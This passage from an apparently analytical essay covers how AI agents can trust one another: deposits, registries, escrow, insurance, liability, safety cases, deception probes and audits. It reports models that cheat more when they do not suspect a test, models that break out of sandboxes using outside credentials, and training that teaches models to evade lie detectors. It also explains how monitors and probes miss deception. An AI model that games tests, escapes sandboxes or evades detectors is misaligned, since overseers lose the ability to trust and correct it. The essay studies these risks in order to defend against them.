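| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.6 |

Harm was higher with attestation in all three programs, though only barely in OpenClaw. Mao and colleagues think attestation made the risky subagent's label more credible. Attestation did improve some other scores, including how often the orchestrator missed a danger in Pi. Hiding the labels improved 20 of the 24 scores, but final harm still rose slightly in two of the three programs. The forced check lowered final harm only in OpenCode, and only slightly, while raising the time per task there from 153 to 341 seconds. Because the study used only one orchestrator, its results are a reason to be cautious about attested names but can't yet provide a reliable estimate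 of their effect.

The explanation is plausible, because the attestation confirmed which model a subagent was but did not cover the secret instructions that made it dangerous. An attestation that included the instructions might have exposed the problem, if somebody had an approved version to compare them with.

A check may also protect B better if its result goes to ordinary code rather than to the model. When Louck and colleagues presented every package description to the agent as its publisher's own statement, the false claims still worked all 72 times. The agent repeated who had made the claim and then reasoned as if it were true. B would therefore be safer if its payment code refused any refund for which Alice's grant failed the check, whatever the model had concluded about A.

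## Deposits, insurance and liability

The importer could learn from credentials and attestation who runs the stranger and which software it uses, but not whether it would steal given the chance. The importer may not need to know this if the stranger's operator would lose more from a theft than it would gain. The simplest way to arrange this is a stake, which is a deposit the operator forfeits if the stranger steals.

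### How large a deposit has to be

Write G for what the operator gains by cheating, D for the deposit, and c for the chance that somebody catches the cheat and proves it. Cheating doesn't pay, on average, if

c × D ≥ G, or D ≥ G / c

With a gain of 10,000 and a 20% chance of detection, the deposit must be 50,000. It must be much larger than the gain because four thefts in five go unpunished. If an operator that is caught must also return the 10,000, a deposit of 40,000 is enough.

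Better detection reduces the deposit needed. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of agents, uses detection chances of 0.33 to 0.67 for its second level of verification, which would require a deposit of about 15,000 to 30,000. No deposit is large enough if the chance of detection is zero, and the paper's estimates for agents that manipulate timing range from about zero to more than 0.9, depending on the level of verification.

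Suppose ten copies of an agent share one deposit, which the operator forfeits if anyone catches any of them. If all ten cheat, they gain 100,000. If each copy's detection is independent, the chance that all ten escape is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107. The chance that at least one is caught is then about 0.893, so the deposit must be 100,000/0.893, or about 112,000. If the copies all escape or all fail together, the chance of detection stays at 20% and the deposit must be 500,000.

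| Copies behind one deposit | Deposit if detection is independent | Deposit if all escape or fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 10 | 112,000 | 500,000 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 |

Copies with the same configuration tend to pass or fail the same checks, so the right-hand column is the safer guide. An operator may also split its business among many small identities, each with a small deposit. Hu and Rong recommend deposits that rise with the harm an agent could do, and measures that make new identities harder to get.

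The calculation assumes that the deposit's owner minds losing the money. A model may not mind, and a saboteur may not either if their employer wants the damage and treats the deposit as an expense. A criminal who hijacks someone else's agent doesn't lose the deposit, although the risk of losing it gives the agent's operator a good reason to secure the agent.

The calculation also assumes that somebody can establish fault reliably. If a judge wrongly finds misconduct in 1% of honest jobs, a deposit of 50,000 costs an honest operator 500 per job on average. An operator that earns less than that per job will leave the market. The deterrent also weakens, because cheating now raises the chance of losing the deposit by only 19 percentage points. To compensate, the deposit must rise to about 52,600.

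Someone must also decide what counts as fault. Hu and Rong note that punishing only deliberate harm lets careless operators off, while punishing accidents may scare away honest ones. For agents that can deceive, it seems better to penalize harm regardless of intent, because an agent that causes harm deliberately will try to pass it off as an accident. Hu and Rong would pay forfeited deposits to the victims or to whoever checked the work. This encourages people to look for misconduct, but it also gives them a reason to make false accusations.

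### What ERC-8004 provides

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed three public registries through which agents on Ethereum could find and assess one another. Developers have since revised the design, and the table shows its status in September 2026, according to *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), a guide from the blockchain services company Alchemy.

| Registry | What it records | Deployment | Who judges |
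|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A token for each agent, linked to a file describing its services | Live since January | Nobody checks that the description is true |
| Reputation | Scores from clients, with optional evidence | Live since January | Each reader decides which scores to count |
| Validation | A validator's score from 0 to 100 for a piece of work | Withdrawn for rework | The validator named in the request |

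The validation registry comes closest to a court, but a victim can't bring a case in it. The autumn 2025 text of Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, by De Rossi and colleagues, lets only an agent's owner or operator request a validation of that agent. The request names the validator, which can be a single trusted agent, a committee or a service with its own deposit. If the stranger stole the importer's money, the importer could leave a bad score, and the stranger could attach a reply. The importer's main protection is that it can ignore validators it doesn't trust.

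None of the registries holds a deposit or orders a refund. The standard leaves payments and penalties to other systems. In the staked validation that Singh describes, the validator risks losing a deposit if it reports falsely, which gives it a reason to be honest but does not penalize a dishonest agent.

The live registries hold many entries but little evidence. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted more than 170,000 registered agents on three blockchains by 13 May. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file with at least one service endpoint. The paper also found more than 150,000 feedback records, far more than Ramji and colleagues reported. But over 98% of the records included neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task, and it flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as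 probable Sybils. The standard bars owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can easily do so from a second wallet.

### Mandates, escrow and refunds

Other protocols, such as AP2, handle payments. Hu and Rong describe how an AP2 mandate can record a spending limit, a summary of the shopping cart and whether a person was present. If an agent with a limit of 500 spends 700, the mandate shows that the agent exceeded its authority. If the agent spends 400 on the wrong goods, the mandate may help the seller more than the buyer, because it shows that the buyer authorised the payment. AP2 has no deposits of its own, so a wronged buyer depends on chargebacks, insurance or the law.

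Singh points out that card networks can reverse a payment, known as a chargeback, because they stand between buyer and seller. Many agent payments have no such intermediary. Under x402, a payment protocol that Coinbase started, a server answers a request with a price, and the agent pays and repeats the request. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that x402 handled over 160 million agent payments in the year before June 2026. If the seller sends something worthless after a blockchain payment, the buyer mostly has to rely on the seller for a refund.

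Escrow reintroduces an intermediary between agents. Mao and colleagues describe the Agent Commerce Protocol, which the company Virtuals runs on its platform. Two agents sign an agreement, the buyer's payment and the seller's work go into escrow, and an evaluator agent decides whether the work meets the terms. The payment then goes to the seller or back to the buyer. ERC-8183, proposed in March 2026, would make this arrangement a general standard. Its designers cited over $3 million in payments between agents on the Virtuals platform without escrow or verification, but nobody has audited that figure.

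The evaluator becomes an obvious target for bribery and hacking. Escrow also protects only the money held in it. If the stranger charged the importer a fee of 1 to forward a payment of 80, holding the fee in escrow would hardly deter theft, because the stranger would lose the fee of 1 but keep the 80. The importer would also need a deposit from the stranger.

### Insurance for agent failures

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) combines a deposit with a narrow promise. A provider might promise, for example, that its email assistant will write only to people on a given list. The provider registers the promise as a rule that a program can check, sets a payout for each breach and funds a reserve. While the agent works, software records its actions, and the provider publishes hashes of the record so it can't alter the record later.

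A user who suspects a breach files a challenge and posts a bond. The provider gives the record to a verifier, which compares it with the published hashes and applies the rule. If the claim succeeds, an escrow program pays it from whatever is left in the reserve, so late claimants could receive nothing after a large failure. The hashes also don't show that the record was complete when the provider made it. Still, a judge can decide whether an agent wrote to somebody outside the list much more easily than whether it acted dishonestly, and a provider could make many promises of this kind.

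In *Quantifying Trust* (2026), a separate underwriter assesses each payment and sets the customer's premium and the collateral the business agent must put up. The collateral ranges from close to zero for jobs that look safe to nearly the full sum for jobs that look dangerous. If a covered failure occurs, the underwriter reimburses the customer; otherwise, the business agent gets its collateral back. If the customer refuses to pay the premium, the job needs a human override to go ahead.

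The underwriter can misjudge the risk. Suppose 1% of jobs fail, and the underwriter flags 90% of those but also 5% of the sound ones. It will flag 5.85% of all jobs, so most of the agents that have to post high collateral will be honest.

Insurance protects the importer from a loss it can't afford, but it doesn't make a bad partner worth relying on. Relying on a partner that succeeds 95% of the time was worth 15 to the importer on average. A fair premium for covering the possible loss of 80 is 5% of 80, or 4, and the average after paying it is still 15. The importer may also learn something about the partner from the premium, since an insurer that charges 40 to cover a loss of 80 evidently thinks the partner will fail about half the time. But an insured importer has less reason to check its partners, so an insurer would probably want it to bear part of any loss.

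Zhang and colleagues' AgentValve limits losses without a judge. Each agent limits how much it will risk on each agent it links to, and a payment must pass along a path of these links with enough unused capacity. If honest agents extend two links of 10 each to a group of cheats, the cheats can take at most 20 through them, even if they invent thousands of identities and claim to trust one another with millions. A good or neutral report frees the capacity for reuse, and a bad one uses it up permanently. In tests with up to 10,000 false identities, losses stayed within the limit, and approving a common payment cost $0.04 to $0.21. The system doesn't repay victims, though, and it needs some honest agents from the start.

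### Holding operators liable

The arrangements above require someone to consent in advance. Courts can make an operator pay without its consent, and they can compensate people who never dealt with its agent. Hugging Face, for example, had no prior dealings with the agents that attacked it. But a court first needs to know whose agent did the harm.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a man who lets an agent improve his slow home internet. The agent starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out some cheap open-source agents, which use an outside mapping service. Three months later, the FBI arrives because his network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The cheap agents no longer exist, the surviving agents insist that they followed his instructions, and nobody claims the agent that authorised the connection.

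Long chains of delegation make this much worse. If each handover independently has a 90% chance of leaving usable records, an investigator can trace a chain of ten only about 35% of the time. This lowers c in the deterrence condition, so the penalty has to be nearly three times as large. Signed records of who delegated to whom would help, but operators who fear lawsuits have a reason not to keep them.

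Even an operator that a court can identify may be abroad, dead or unable to pay. Arbel and colleagues also argue that liability for operators deters little when no reasonable precaution would have prevented the harm. They compare this to holding Walmart liable for a murder committed by an employee, but not punishing the employee. Operators can't foresee or watch every decision their agents make, and trying to watch them all would defeat the purpose of using agents.

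I think this understates what liability for operators can do. An operator that must pay for every harm its agent causes, however careful the operator was, has a reason to use the agent less, limit its powers, buy a safer one or press developers for better models. This rule may be harsh on careful operators, but it doesn't require a court to decide what they should have foreseen.

### Corporations run by AI and owned by people

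Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which people would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A public registry would list its owners and public keys, and anyone dealing with one of its agents could check that the agent had authority to, say, spend up to $10,000.

The managing agent would hold a private key and could issue narrower permissions to other agents. Anything an agent did with those permissions would legally be the corporation's act, so the corporation couldn't escape a claim by blaming a subagent. The victim could sue a defendant with assets, and the court wouldn't need to work out which of 17 copies had made the decision.

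The proposal is also meant to influence the agents themselves. Whatever goal an agent pursues, it needs money and computing power, so confiscating the corporation's assets makes the goal harder to reach, even if the agent doesn't fear punishment. A managing agent would therefore have a reason to give broad powers only to agents that shared its goals, and corporations that delegated carelessly would tend to run out of money. Arbel and colleagues predict, but have not shown, that the surviving corporations would behave as coherent agents that respond to legal penalties. The prediction depends on agents planning far enough ahead to care about losing resources.

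Limited liability weakens the deterrent. Arbel and colleagues would normally limit owners' losses to what they had invested, partly to encourage people to use the new form. If a corporation has assets of 20,000 and a 20% chance of being caught, its expected loss is at most 4,000, so it isn't deterred from a theft worth more than that. Its owners could also take money out before a victim sued. Courts can already hold owners personally liable for fraud or for giving a company too little capital, and Arbel and colleagues are open to unlimited liability if experience shows a need for it. Minimum capital requirements or compulsory insurance would address the problem sooner.

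An agent might also behave well only until its corporation has enough money for the agent to do serious harm. Arbel and colleagues reply that the corporation's wealth would at least be visible and could be confiscated, and that an agent with a legal way to pursue its goals has less reason to go rogue. But confiscation works only if a court can act before the agent moves the assets or does the damage.

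Argentina's government has already proposed something similar. On 29 May it sent Congress a bill to allow "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents. Such a company would have to put "Automatizada" in its name and would be liable with its assets for harm its agents caused. In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib say the bill would label these companies without restraining them. It has no key system and doesn't require companies to disclose their owners, so a victim might never learn which company to sue.

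The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to financial and political systems. Arbel and colleagues answer that agents are entering those systems anyway, and that the choice is whether they do so anonymously. The economist Shruti Rajagopalan, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), raises a more practical objection. She argues that for two thousand years nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to Hindu idols and rivers, have worked through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. An A-corp would have human owners, but they might know nothing about how it runs. Requiring each A-corp to name a responsible human officer would meet much of this objection, but it would somewhat reduce the autonomy that makes the form attractive.

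### The poor, the undetected and the ownerless

Large deposits favour the wealthy, just as entry fees do, and Hu and Rong warn that a few rich operators could come to dominate. Smaller deposits for smaller jobs would let newcomers start with less capital. An insurer could also post the deposit for a fee based on the operator's risk, so that a safe operator wouldn't be penalised for lacking capital. But the insurer would know little about a newcomer and would probably charge it more, much as customers treat new names badly when names are easy to replace.

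Harm that nobody detects is a more serious problem, because raising the penalty can't make up for a zero chance of detection. Random audits can raise that chance, but they can't help with a single disaster that costs more than anyone involved could pay. A deposit large enough to deter an agent may also be much smaller than the damage the agent could do. An agent that gains 10,000 by stealing a password could cause millions in losses. Only limits on what the agent can do would help before the damage is done.

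Some agents may have no owner that anyone can reach. A business can refuse to deal with them, but a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car has no such choice. Arbel and colleagues would therefore eventually require agents that act in public to belong to registered A-corps, and businesses to check their credentials, perhaps starting with finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure. They expect sellers of computing power to prefer registered customers, whose contracts courts can enforce. This would hinder an ownerless agent that has to rent its computers much more than one running on stolen machines.

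## What tests, audits and internal evidence can establish

Courts and insurers mostly deal with an agent after it has done harm. Before the importer lets its own purchasing agent buy stock without a person approving each order, it wants reason to expect that little will go wrong. Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power set out such reasons in a safety case, which consists of a claim that a system is safe enough for a particular use, evidence, and an argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

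### A safety case for a purchasing agent

Suppose a testing firm writes a safety case claiming that the agent will lose the importer less than 100 a month on average. The table shows the argument with invented evidence, and what happens to each step if the agent can deceive or if somebody changes its configuration after the firm has certified it.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | If the agent can deceive | If its configuration changes |
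|---|---|---|---|
| It can spend at most 10,000 a month, and only with approved suppliers | The bank enforces both limits and refused all 500 forbidden payments in a test | Holds | Holds, unless the agent gains another way to pay |
| It rarely orders the wrong goods by mistake | 2 of 1,000 test orders were wrong | Mostly holds | Fails until someone repeats the test |
| It doesn't misspend money on purpose | It never did so in the test orders | Fails | Fails until someone repeats the test |
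| A monitor would stop most deliberate misspending | A second model stopped 95 of the 100 bad orders that testers planted | May fail | May fail |
| The agent in use is the one the firm tested | Attestation of the configuration | Holds, if the attestation covers every part | Fails, but the attestation should reveal the change |

Mistakes waste 0.2% of 10,000, or 20 a month. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that the agent is dishonest and would misspend everything it could. If the monitor stops 95% of that, dishonesty adds an average of 0.05 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 25, and the total of 45 is well within the claim. But the monitor caught bad orders that the testers chose, and a deceptive agent would choose its own. If the monitor stopped none of those, dishonesty would add an average of 500 and the claim would be badly wrong. The test orders also can't lower the 5% much, because a dishonest agent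 can pass a test it recognises.

The importer could make the claim true without finding out whether its agent is honest. If the bank limited the agent's spending to 1,900 a month, the average loss would be about 99, even if the tests and the monitor were useless against a deceptive agent. The bank's limit is the only step that protects the importer from both problems, and it does so by making the agent less useful.

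A developer can't cap the damage from a general-purpose model as neatly, so its argument has to rely more on what the model is like. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out the company's case about misalignment in eight claims. One is that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that nobody has noticed. Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their alignment. A deceptive model couldn't change the record of its training, though it could spoil the tests. Other claims concern what would happen if the company were wrong about the model. Here Anthropic is less confident, saying only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe caused by such misalignment.

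The report also lists its own limitations. One is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

### When the model suspects a test

Estimates of evaluation awareness vary widely, partly because testers measure different things. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives the highest figure, reporting that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2, which cheema discusses, is 43%. It counts transcripts of an automated audit in which awareness of a test seemed to have shaped something the model chose to do. An investigator with tools for reading the model's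 internal states reviewed the transcripts, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meeting that standard.

| Model | What the testers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Correctly identified an evaluation | 80% |
| Opus 4.6 | Disclosed that it was aware of an evaluation | 2.3% |
| Mythos 5.2, before release | Considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation | 96% |
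| Mythos 5.2 | Internal signs that awareness had shaped a choice | 43% |
| Opus 5.5 | The same internal signs | 36% |

A model can suspect that it is being tested and then dismiss the idea, and it may have the same suspicion during real work. The 96% is therefore not the share of tests that models recognized as tests.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low. It refers to the August *Risk Report* for the reason, which is greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic kept the low rating for Mythos 5.2 in November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the new model used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened test environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.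 Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict. The lower rate could mean that the model has become better behaved or that it behaves better when it suspects a test.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with the low rating but complains that Anthropic's decisions about risk categories come down to "vibes". More specifically, cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how far awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

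In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

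OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, they compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one, raising the success rate if the stated purpose was right and lowering it if the purpose was wrong.

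These results may be compatible. The line that peralice added told the model that it was taking a benchmark and also what the benchmark measured, and knowing the purpose may have mattered more. If so, it is more important to find out what a model thinks the tester wants than whether it knows it's being tested.

So evaluation awareness doesn't always make a model look better than it is. For the importer, though, a test that overrates an agent is worse than one that underrates it. An underrated agent might lose a job it deserved, but an overrated one might get access to the bank account. Apollo Research (2026) argues that the problem will become harder to see, because more capable models should be better at concealing their awareness. OpenAI has started to track the gap between tests and real work directly. This seems the right response, although real work supplies few examples of the damaging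 betrayals that the importer most wants to know about.

### How a lie detector reads a model

If behaviour in tests is unreliable, investigators can look inside the model with a probe, which reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. Most monitors instead read what an agent does and the reasoning it writes down. AISI has tracked how well this works, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they expected.

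Researchers build a probe in four steps:

1. They collect transcripts in which they know whether the model's statements are true. For example, a tool may have reported that a payment failed, after which the model says that it succeeded.
2. They run the model on each transcript and record its activations at chosen layers and words.
3. They fit a small classifier that separates the activations for false statements from those for honest ones.
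4. They choose a score above which the probe raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more lies but also flags more honest statements.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes one of the simplest classifiers. It averages the activations for each group and takes the difference:

w = average for deceptive statements − average for honest statements

The score for a new statement with activations h is the dot product w · h, which is high when h points in the same direction as w. The score is a single number, so it can't be used to determine what the lie was about or why the model told it.

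In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained larger probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources to detect statements that the model itself believes to be false. To apply these probes to actions like theft, which aren't statements, they follow each of an agent's actions with a question, such as whether it did anything the user hadn't asked for. They then supply the answers "Yes" and "No" in turn and compare the probe's scores. The "No" should look more like a lie for a dishonest agent than for an honest one.

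Researchers usually report a probe's accuracy as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest statement. Guessing gives 50%. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on agents with a hidden side task, a situation unlike most of the training data. The probes scored 98.7% on one set of tasks and 98.0% on another. The best monitors that read only the agents' actions scored 97.7% and 97.6%, and the researchers say those monitors were far more expensive to run.

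A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many cases of deception when its threshold is set to limit false alarms. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe reached an AUROC of 97.9% on records of agents that falsified their work, but it caught little more than half of these cases at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported better figures for a probe trained on a model instructed to be honest or deceptive. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) notes that they tested it on cases where the model deceived without being told to, such as hiding insider trading.

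| Probe | What it had to catch | AUROC | Share caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025 | Several kinds of deception outside its training data | 96–99.9% | 95–99% | 1% of ordinary chats |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026 | False denials of a hidden goal | 99.5% | 94% | 3% |
| *AgentDecept*, 2026 | Falsified work by agents | 97.9% | 56.8% | 2% of neutral turns |
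| *AgentDecept*, stricter threshold | Falsified work by agents | 97.9% | 18.9% | 1% of neutral turns |

Even a probe that catches 94% of lies with a false-alarm rate of 3% would raise mostly false alarms where lies are rare. If 100 of 10,000 denials are lies, it catches 94 of them but also flags 297 honest denials, so only about one alarm in four is genuine. *AgentDecept* reports false alarms per turn, and these add up over long jobs. If each turn has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, about a third of honest 20-turn runs will trigger at least one. A probe like this can help investigators decide which transcripts to read first, but it would be a poor basis for confiscating an operator's deposit.

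In the hidden-goal experiment, Hollinsworth and colleagues had two versions of a model deny having the same goal in the same words, though only one of them had it. With the written reasoning removed, nothing in the transcripts could distinguish the lying model from the honest one, so the probe that told them apart must have used something inside them. *AgentDecept* instead replayed the records of Google's Gemini agents through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations. Its probe therefore detected how the text looked to a reader, and couldn't have caught a lie that left no trace in the text. But an outsider with only a transcript could use it, without access to the agent's own activations.

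### Deception unlike the training data

A probe's accuracy on unfamiliar lies varies a lot with the kind of lie. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector almost perfectly separated true answers from lies the model was instructed to tell, but barely separated them from lies told without instructions. The insider-trading result from 2025 is more encouraging. However, the agents in the new side-task tests were following instructions, so the 98.7% is weak evidence about an agent that starts to steal on its own.

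Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that different kinds of deception call for different probes. A single universal probe improved AUROC by 0.032 over their baseline, while choosing the best probe for each kind improved it by 0.108. However, the researchers chose those probes after seeing the results, and someone guarding a bank account has to choose beforehand. They recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception they fear and choose probes for those kinds. For the importer, these might include false claims about invoices and deliveries.

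A probe can also flag honest behaviour as deceptive. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports failures when eight earlier probes were tested on models playing characters who contradict known facts. An actor who says the earth is flat knowingly says something false, but isn't deceiving the audience.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also acknowledge that most of their training data is artificial and that only 5.5% of it contains written reasoning. They add that their probes don't aim to catch statements that are true but misleading. A stranger's agent could therefore deceive the importer into a bad deal by selecting true facts, without setting off a detector of this kind.

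### Training against the detector

A developer who has a lie detector may be tempted to train the model until the detector stops flagging lies. This training might teach the model to stop lying, or it might teach the model to tell lies that the detector misses. The detector's score would be low in both cases.

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) found that training a model against a lie detector can make it honest or teach it to evade the detector. In one training method, the model tries out many answers of its own. Some models trained this way ended up deceiving in more than 85% of cases while evading the detector. The same method produced honest models if the detector caught a large enough share of lies, or if training kept the model close to its original behaviour. Another method, which learns from a fixed set of answers, kept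 deception below 25% at realistic levels of detector accuracy. A developer may not know that its detector is weak on the lies that matter, and training against that detector may then teach the model to deceive.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* reports a somewhat reassuring result. Its detector read the original model's activations throughout, so a detector fitted to the newly trained model might have given different results. Retraining the detector on the new model's activations made no meaningful difference at either 8 billion or 70 billion parameters. But training gave the model little incentive to change its activations when the detector wasn't reading them, so this doesn't settle what would happen if the detector did read them.

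Training pressure on a model's written reasoning also makes that reasoning less reliable as evidence. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that developers of frontier models have applied such pressure by accident several times.

A sensible precaution is to keep at least one detector out of training and use it only for audits. But passing the audit becomes weaker evidence if a developer uses it to choose between models. Suppose a deceptive model has a 5% chance of passing the reserved detector. If a developer tries 20 such models, independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The developer will then release that model, believing the problem is gone. An auditor should therefore ask how many earlier models failed, as well as whether this one passed.

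### Who audits, and who pays

So far, developers have produced most of this evidence about their own models. OpenAI, for example, said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff and then to release. A company that writes its own safety case knows the system best, but it also has the most to gain from a favourable conclusion.

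Outside checks are increasing. On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline implements voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January, so some auditors may start work before the requirements for passing are settled.

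An auditor that an AI company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient if it wants to be hired again. Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provide good evidence that this matters. Factories there used to pick and pay their auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of a reform that assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked their work with repeat measurements. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. An AI company could pay into a similar fund without choosing its auditor.

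An unpaid auditor isn't necessarily independent. METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5.2 before its release under an unpaid agreement. METR could use the model and had some information from Anthropic, including answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text. The evaluation concerned how far the model could speed up AI research, so it doesn't establish that the model is honest. METR also refers readers to a later assessment for which it had much more internal information.

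For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and they call the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A review based only on a company's own report can find a bad inference in the safety case, but it can't show whether the company left out an unfavorable test result.

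| What the auditor can examine | What it can establish | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The company's report | Whether the conclusions follow from the stated evidence | Evidence that the company omitted |
| The model, through ordinary access | How it behaves in the auditor's own tests | Different behaviour outside tests |
| Logs of real work | What it has done on the job | Misconduct that the logs don't show |
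| Activations and training records | Some hidden lies, and pressure on detectors during training | Kinds of deception that nobody has built a probe for |

A public regulator has less need to stay on good terms with the company. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*). These powers could get an auditor access that a company would prefer to refuse. The Commission still needs people who know what to look for, and some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts companies' internal testing outside its authority. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic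 and OpenAI as soon as that month, which may test this argument.

### Using an audit at the moment of dealing

The importer's agent cannot learn from any of these audits what to do when a stranger offers to make a payment. Israelsen and Ahmed observe that structured evidence of this sort is usually used for certification, and people can rarely use it to adjust their trust in real time. The published reports are long documents about models, and an auditor who examined only the stranger's model would not know whether someone had secretly instructed the stranger to misdirect large payments.

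A more useful result would be a short signed certificate for one configuration and one kind of job. It would state who ran the tests, the amount at risk in them, the number of trials and failures, and an expiry date. The importer's payment code could check the signature, use attestation to confirm that the certified version was running, and refuse any payment larger than those in the tests. For a loss of 1,980, the importer needed a partner that behaves well at least 99% of the time. Before signing, a tester would need 299 independent trials without a failure to be 95% confident of that, because an agent that failed one time in a hundred would pass them all with probability 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5%.

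That calculation holds only if the agent treats trials and real payments alike, so a certificate for an agent that might deceive also needs support from probes, surprise checks on real work, or a deposit. The certificate also covers only the tested configuration. If each trial costs 1 and the stranger's operator updates its agent every week, repeating all 299 trials would cost about 300 a week. A payment firm with 10,000 customers could easily afford this, but a small one might have to update less often or work without a certificate.

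## Inspecting, simulating and binding another agent

An AI agent's operator could let others inspect the agent and test a copy of it, which nobody can do with a human clerk. The importer could read the stranger's configuration, run a copy of the stranger on the actual invoice and see where it would send the money. The importer could also ask the operator to change the stranger's software so that it can only pay the supplier. All of this would happen before the deal, so it wouldn't depend on the stranger fearing punishment later.

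### Programs that read each other

In the helping game, where helping costs the helper 1 and gives the partner 4, an agent that meets a stranger only once does better by refusing. Suppose instead that each operator submits a program to play for it, and that each program can read the other before choosing. One program that works is

help if the partner's program is identical to this one; otherwise refuse

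If both operators submit this program, each gets 3. An operator that submitted anything else would be refused and get 0 at best, so neither has a reason to switch. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named this kind of stable pairing a program equilibrium in 2004, although *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the program back to 1984.

The program is very fragile. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld, a computer scientist, points out that one extra space would break it. Writing the same rule the other way round, as "if the programs differ, refuse; otherwise help", would also break it. Two firms that wrote their agents separately would almost never produce the same text.

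Program equilibria can also be unfair. Suppose the agreed programs make one agent help 60% of the time and the other help every time, and each refuses to help if the other isn't running its agreed program. The operator of the agent that always helps gets 4 × 0.6 − 1 = 1.4 on average, less than half of what the other operator gets. It still has no reason to switch programs, because it would then get at most 0.

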